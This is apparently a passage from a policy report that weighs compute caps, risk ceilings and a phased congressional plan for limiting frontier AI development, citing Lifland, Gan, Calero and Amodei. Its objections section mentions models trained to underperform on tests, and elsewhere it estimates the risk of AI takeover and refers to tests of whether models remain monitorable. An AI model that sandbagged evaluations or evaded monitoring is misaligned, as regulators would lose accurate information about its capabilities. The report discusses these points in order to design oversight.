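A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. A capability limit would therefore set the lowest perplexity a model may reach.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could improve how long and how well a model reasons without getting any closer to the limit, so OpenAI would use other tests as well. InfoCom also notes that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Amodei's plan, by contrast, gives the decision to an agency.

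Governments could also base a limit on how much warning they would have if somebody broke it. The 2015 nuclear deal, for example, limited Iran's uranium and centrifuges so that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, which American officials thought would leave time to respond.

For AI, suppose a dangerous system needs k times the effective computing power of the best permitted one, and a violator's effective computing power grows G times a year. The warning time in years is

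W = ln k ÷ ln G

If the gap is tenfold and G is 7.5, the round figure used earlier for chips and algorithms together, governments have about 14 months. If they stop the violator from getting more chips, only its algorithms improve, so G falls to 3 and governments have about 25 months. So the more tightly governments control chips, the more capable the models they can allow.

Nobody knows the value of k, and a good permitted model would speed up the violator's research, so the actual warning time could be much shorter. If somebody published a better training method, governments would have to lower the limit to keep the same warning time, and might have to withdraw models already in use. They could raise the limit again if inspectors learned to find violators sooner.

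### A cap on monthly risk

Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit the danger itself. Under their fourth option, outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and a company might have to keep that chance below 1% a month. The company could meet the limit by slowing down or by choosing a safer, more expensive design.

The 1% figure is only an example, and it is a very high risk. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month, the chance that at least one caused a catastrophe within a year would be 30%. Lifland and colleagues still think keeping the risk that low could be hard. In their example, going at full speed carries a 75% risk of a permanent AI takeover, and the cap would reduce this to around 40%.

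A government that cares about its lead also has to limit the delay. Lifland and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted, China would need about a year to catch up. To deal with China, Amodei would combine domestic rules with controls on chip exports, limits on remote access to data centres and better protection for models, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Even with these measures, a regulator may have to promise both that the risk will stay low and that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late.

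In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks when both promises can be kept. His scenario runs from an AI that can do all of a company's programming to one that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. This takes 18 months at full speed, so a one-year delay allows 30 months. Without safety research, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling permits, so the research must halve the danger 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing is devoted to safety, for a total of about 17 months.

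If safety research is only 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the same work takes all 30 months. If it is any less productive, both promises cannot be kept under any rule. In practice, productivity must be higher than 57%, because the laboratory also needs compute to develop the model.

Gan then tests a policy he calls "learn-then-replay". The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone, then uses its larger stock of chips to repeat its original path of development while still giving most of its computing to safety. This keeps both promises as long as productivity is at least 69% of the assumed figure. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in his main scenario. Customers would lose all the value of AI services for the first two and a half years, and 13% of the value over the full five years. Between 57% and 69%, it is unclear from the model whether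 any policy would work.

Gan compares six rules, most of them from Lifland and colleagues' list. The differences are clearest if safety research achieves nothing:

| Rule | Effect on the chance of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | Rises by 5.4 percentage points |
| Year-long pause, with all computing serving customers | Falls by 4.7 points if it comes at the start, but rises if it comes after month 13 |
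| Year-long pause, with research computing moved to safety | The same |
| Older models for AI research | Rises by 16.8 points |
| Minimum share for safety, taken only from customers | No change |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | Development stalls when it reaches the ceiling |

In Gan's model, slowing down without learning anything usually adds danger. An early pause is an exception, because the first systems are fairly safe and the extra chips let the laboratory get through the later, more dangerous stages faster. Gan warns that the result could reverse if rushing through those stages is especially dangerous, as people who worry about a compute overhang believe.

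When safety research works, minimum shares reduce the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points across ten versions of his assumptions. A pause that moves computing to safety reduces it by 21 to 68 points. The ceiling's effect ranges from a 74-point reduction to a 24-point increase.

Rules that divide up computing have the same effect on the timetable however productive safety research is, and only the risk varies. A ceiling causes a longer delay when the research is less productive, using up 12 months of lead at the assumed productivity, 25 at half that and 52 at a quarter. A country with a one-year lead would therefore be taking a large gamble by promising to keep to a strict ceiling.

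Gan relies on forecasters' judgements and also assumes that the laboratory obeys the rule, that its stock of chips grows regardless of the rule, and that assessors can measure the danger. The last assumption matters most for the ceiling, because a regulator can't count risk the way it can count chips.

### A phased plan in three steps

Several of these designs could work together. For example, Congress could pass a three-year law that begins with reporting, allows a cap after six months and then raises the cap in steps.

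**Reporting, months 1 to 6.** The law could borrow its scope from Anthropic's proposed framework. The Decoder reports that the framework covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. The three-year law would also make them report how they divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety. The Commerce Department would collect the figures, and outside auditors would check them. If a company disputed an auditor's figure, that figure would stand until an arbitrator ruled.

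Congress would then vote separately on an 18-month cap, covering months 7 to 24. If either chamber voted no, there would be no cap. Under the cap, no company could use more computing for capability research than the largest user was using when the cap began. No company would have to cut back, and any extra chips could serve customers or run published safety research. Companies might expand their research beforehand to raise the cap, although they would have to take chips away from paying customers to do it.

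In months 25 to 36, the limit would double every three months for each company whose newest models had passed their tests. Two outside evaluators would test the models for dangerous capabilities and check whether people could still monitor them. If the evaluators disagreed, a third would decide within 30 days, and the limit would stay the same in the meantime.

If the largest user's chips grew 2.5 times a year and it passed every test, the figures would look like this, with its research computing at the start of the cap as 1:

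| Months since the cap began | Limit | What its chips would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 18 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 21 | 4 | 5.0 |
| 24 | 8 | 6.3 |

After two years the limit would no longer restrain this company. If it failed one test, it would catch up three months later. The evaluators would also have to keep testing while the cap stayed flat, because better methods could keep making the models more capable.

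Both the cap and the rising limit would end 30 months after the cap began, unless both chambers of Congress voted to renew them. When they ended, even a company that had failed every test could immediately use about ten times as much computing for research. For the cap to end on time without allowing this, the law would need a separate, narrower power to block that company's models, like the one in Amodei's principles, and that power would have to outlast the cap.

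If China caught up sooner, Congress could repeal the cap early. Lifland and colleagues expect that the United States could speed up again to stay ahead, though this would take longer if lawmakers disagreed about how close China was.

| Step | Who decides | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Auditors check companies' figures | The auditor's figure stands until an arbitrator rules |
| Starting the cap | Congress, with the president's signature | There is no cap |
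| Each increase | Two outside evaluators | A third decides, and the limit stays put meanwhile |
| Renewal after month 36 | Congress, with the president's signature | The limit lapses |

### Objections to phased limits

Small limits on AI can lead to larger ones. Calero argues that a government with the power to slow AI may use it even when it isn't the best option. Lifland and colleagues expect a similar effect but welcome it, because early limits set a precedent and teach officials how to impose later ones.

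Calero replies that officials could start with a weak limit and loosen it if the danger turned out to be smaller than they feared. Lifland and colleagues also suggest building the means to check companies' computing without yet enforcing anything. A separate vote on the cap would give opponents a chance to stop it, but the auditors and records would already exist, so the cap would be easier to impose than if Congress had done nothing.

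Companies would also have strong reasons to cheat. They could label research as customer service, split into several firms or train a model to do badly on tests. Calero would count related firms together and check each company's figures against the chips it owns. He would keep the separate cap on single training runs because a large run is harder to disguise. Lifland and colleagues think evaluators could expose deliberate underperformance by training the model further on the tested tasks and inspecting the company's research. These checks depend on how much outsiders are allowed to see, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's recent report.

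Alaga and Schuett point out that a company that had fallen behind might even want its own model to fail if the failure also stopped its rivals. The three-step plan removes that incentive by giving each company its own limit. But it allows rivals to continue with similar and perhaps equally dangerous models, which the scheme in *Coordinated pausing* was meant to prevent.

Others suspect that the largest companies want limits because they can afford them. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports the argument of Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, that rules only big laboratories can afford to follow would let those laboratories write the rules and shut out newcomers. But Amodei would exempt smaller companies, and Calero's tax would begin only above a certain amount of computing. A uniform cap would even help smaller companies, which could keep growing while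 the leaders could not.

However, a new company would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor. The big companies may also get the rules they want. Diario TI cites a draft law from Anthropic, disclosed in October, that would have overridden state AI laws. Amodei now wants states to be free to go further.

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei offers no way to control the regulator. Lifland and colleagues accept that this is a particular weakness of the monthly risk cap, since bias in an assessor's judgement would be hard to prove. Compute limits are harder to use against one disliked company, because the same figures apply to every company.

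The opposite complaint is that gradual limits would come too late. Safety experts told Common Dreams that Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances, and Representative Casar wants a ban instead. Alaga and Schuett admit that by the time a model fails a test, it might already be too dangerous for a pause to help. In Gan's scenario, at full speed, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three of the 18 months, so a limit imposed a few months late could miss most of the period when it was needed.

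Lifland and colleagues would start trials now and impose strong limits once AI can do nearly all of a company's programming. Their median forecasts for this fall between 2027 and 2030. They warn that by the time everyone agrees it has happened, AI may have passed more dangerous milestones. They think the government could order a simple pause with almost no preparation. Calero suggests limits that take effect automatically when a measurement crosses a set level.

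The three-step plan is open to this objection because the cap would come only after six months of reporting and a vote. If Congress expected very fast progress, it could impose the cap on the first day and collect the reports while the cap was in force. Congress would then have to set the cap without reliable figures, and opponents would lose the separate vote that lets them keep the plan from going beyond reporting.
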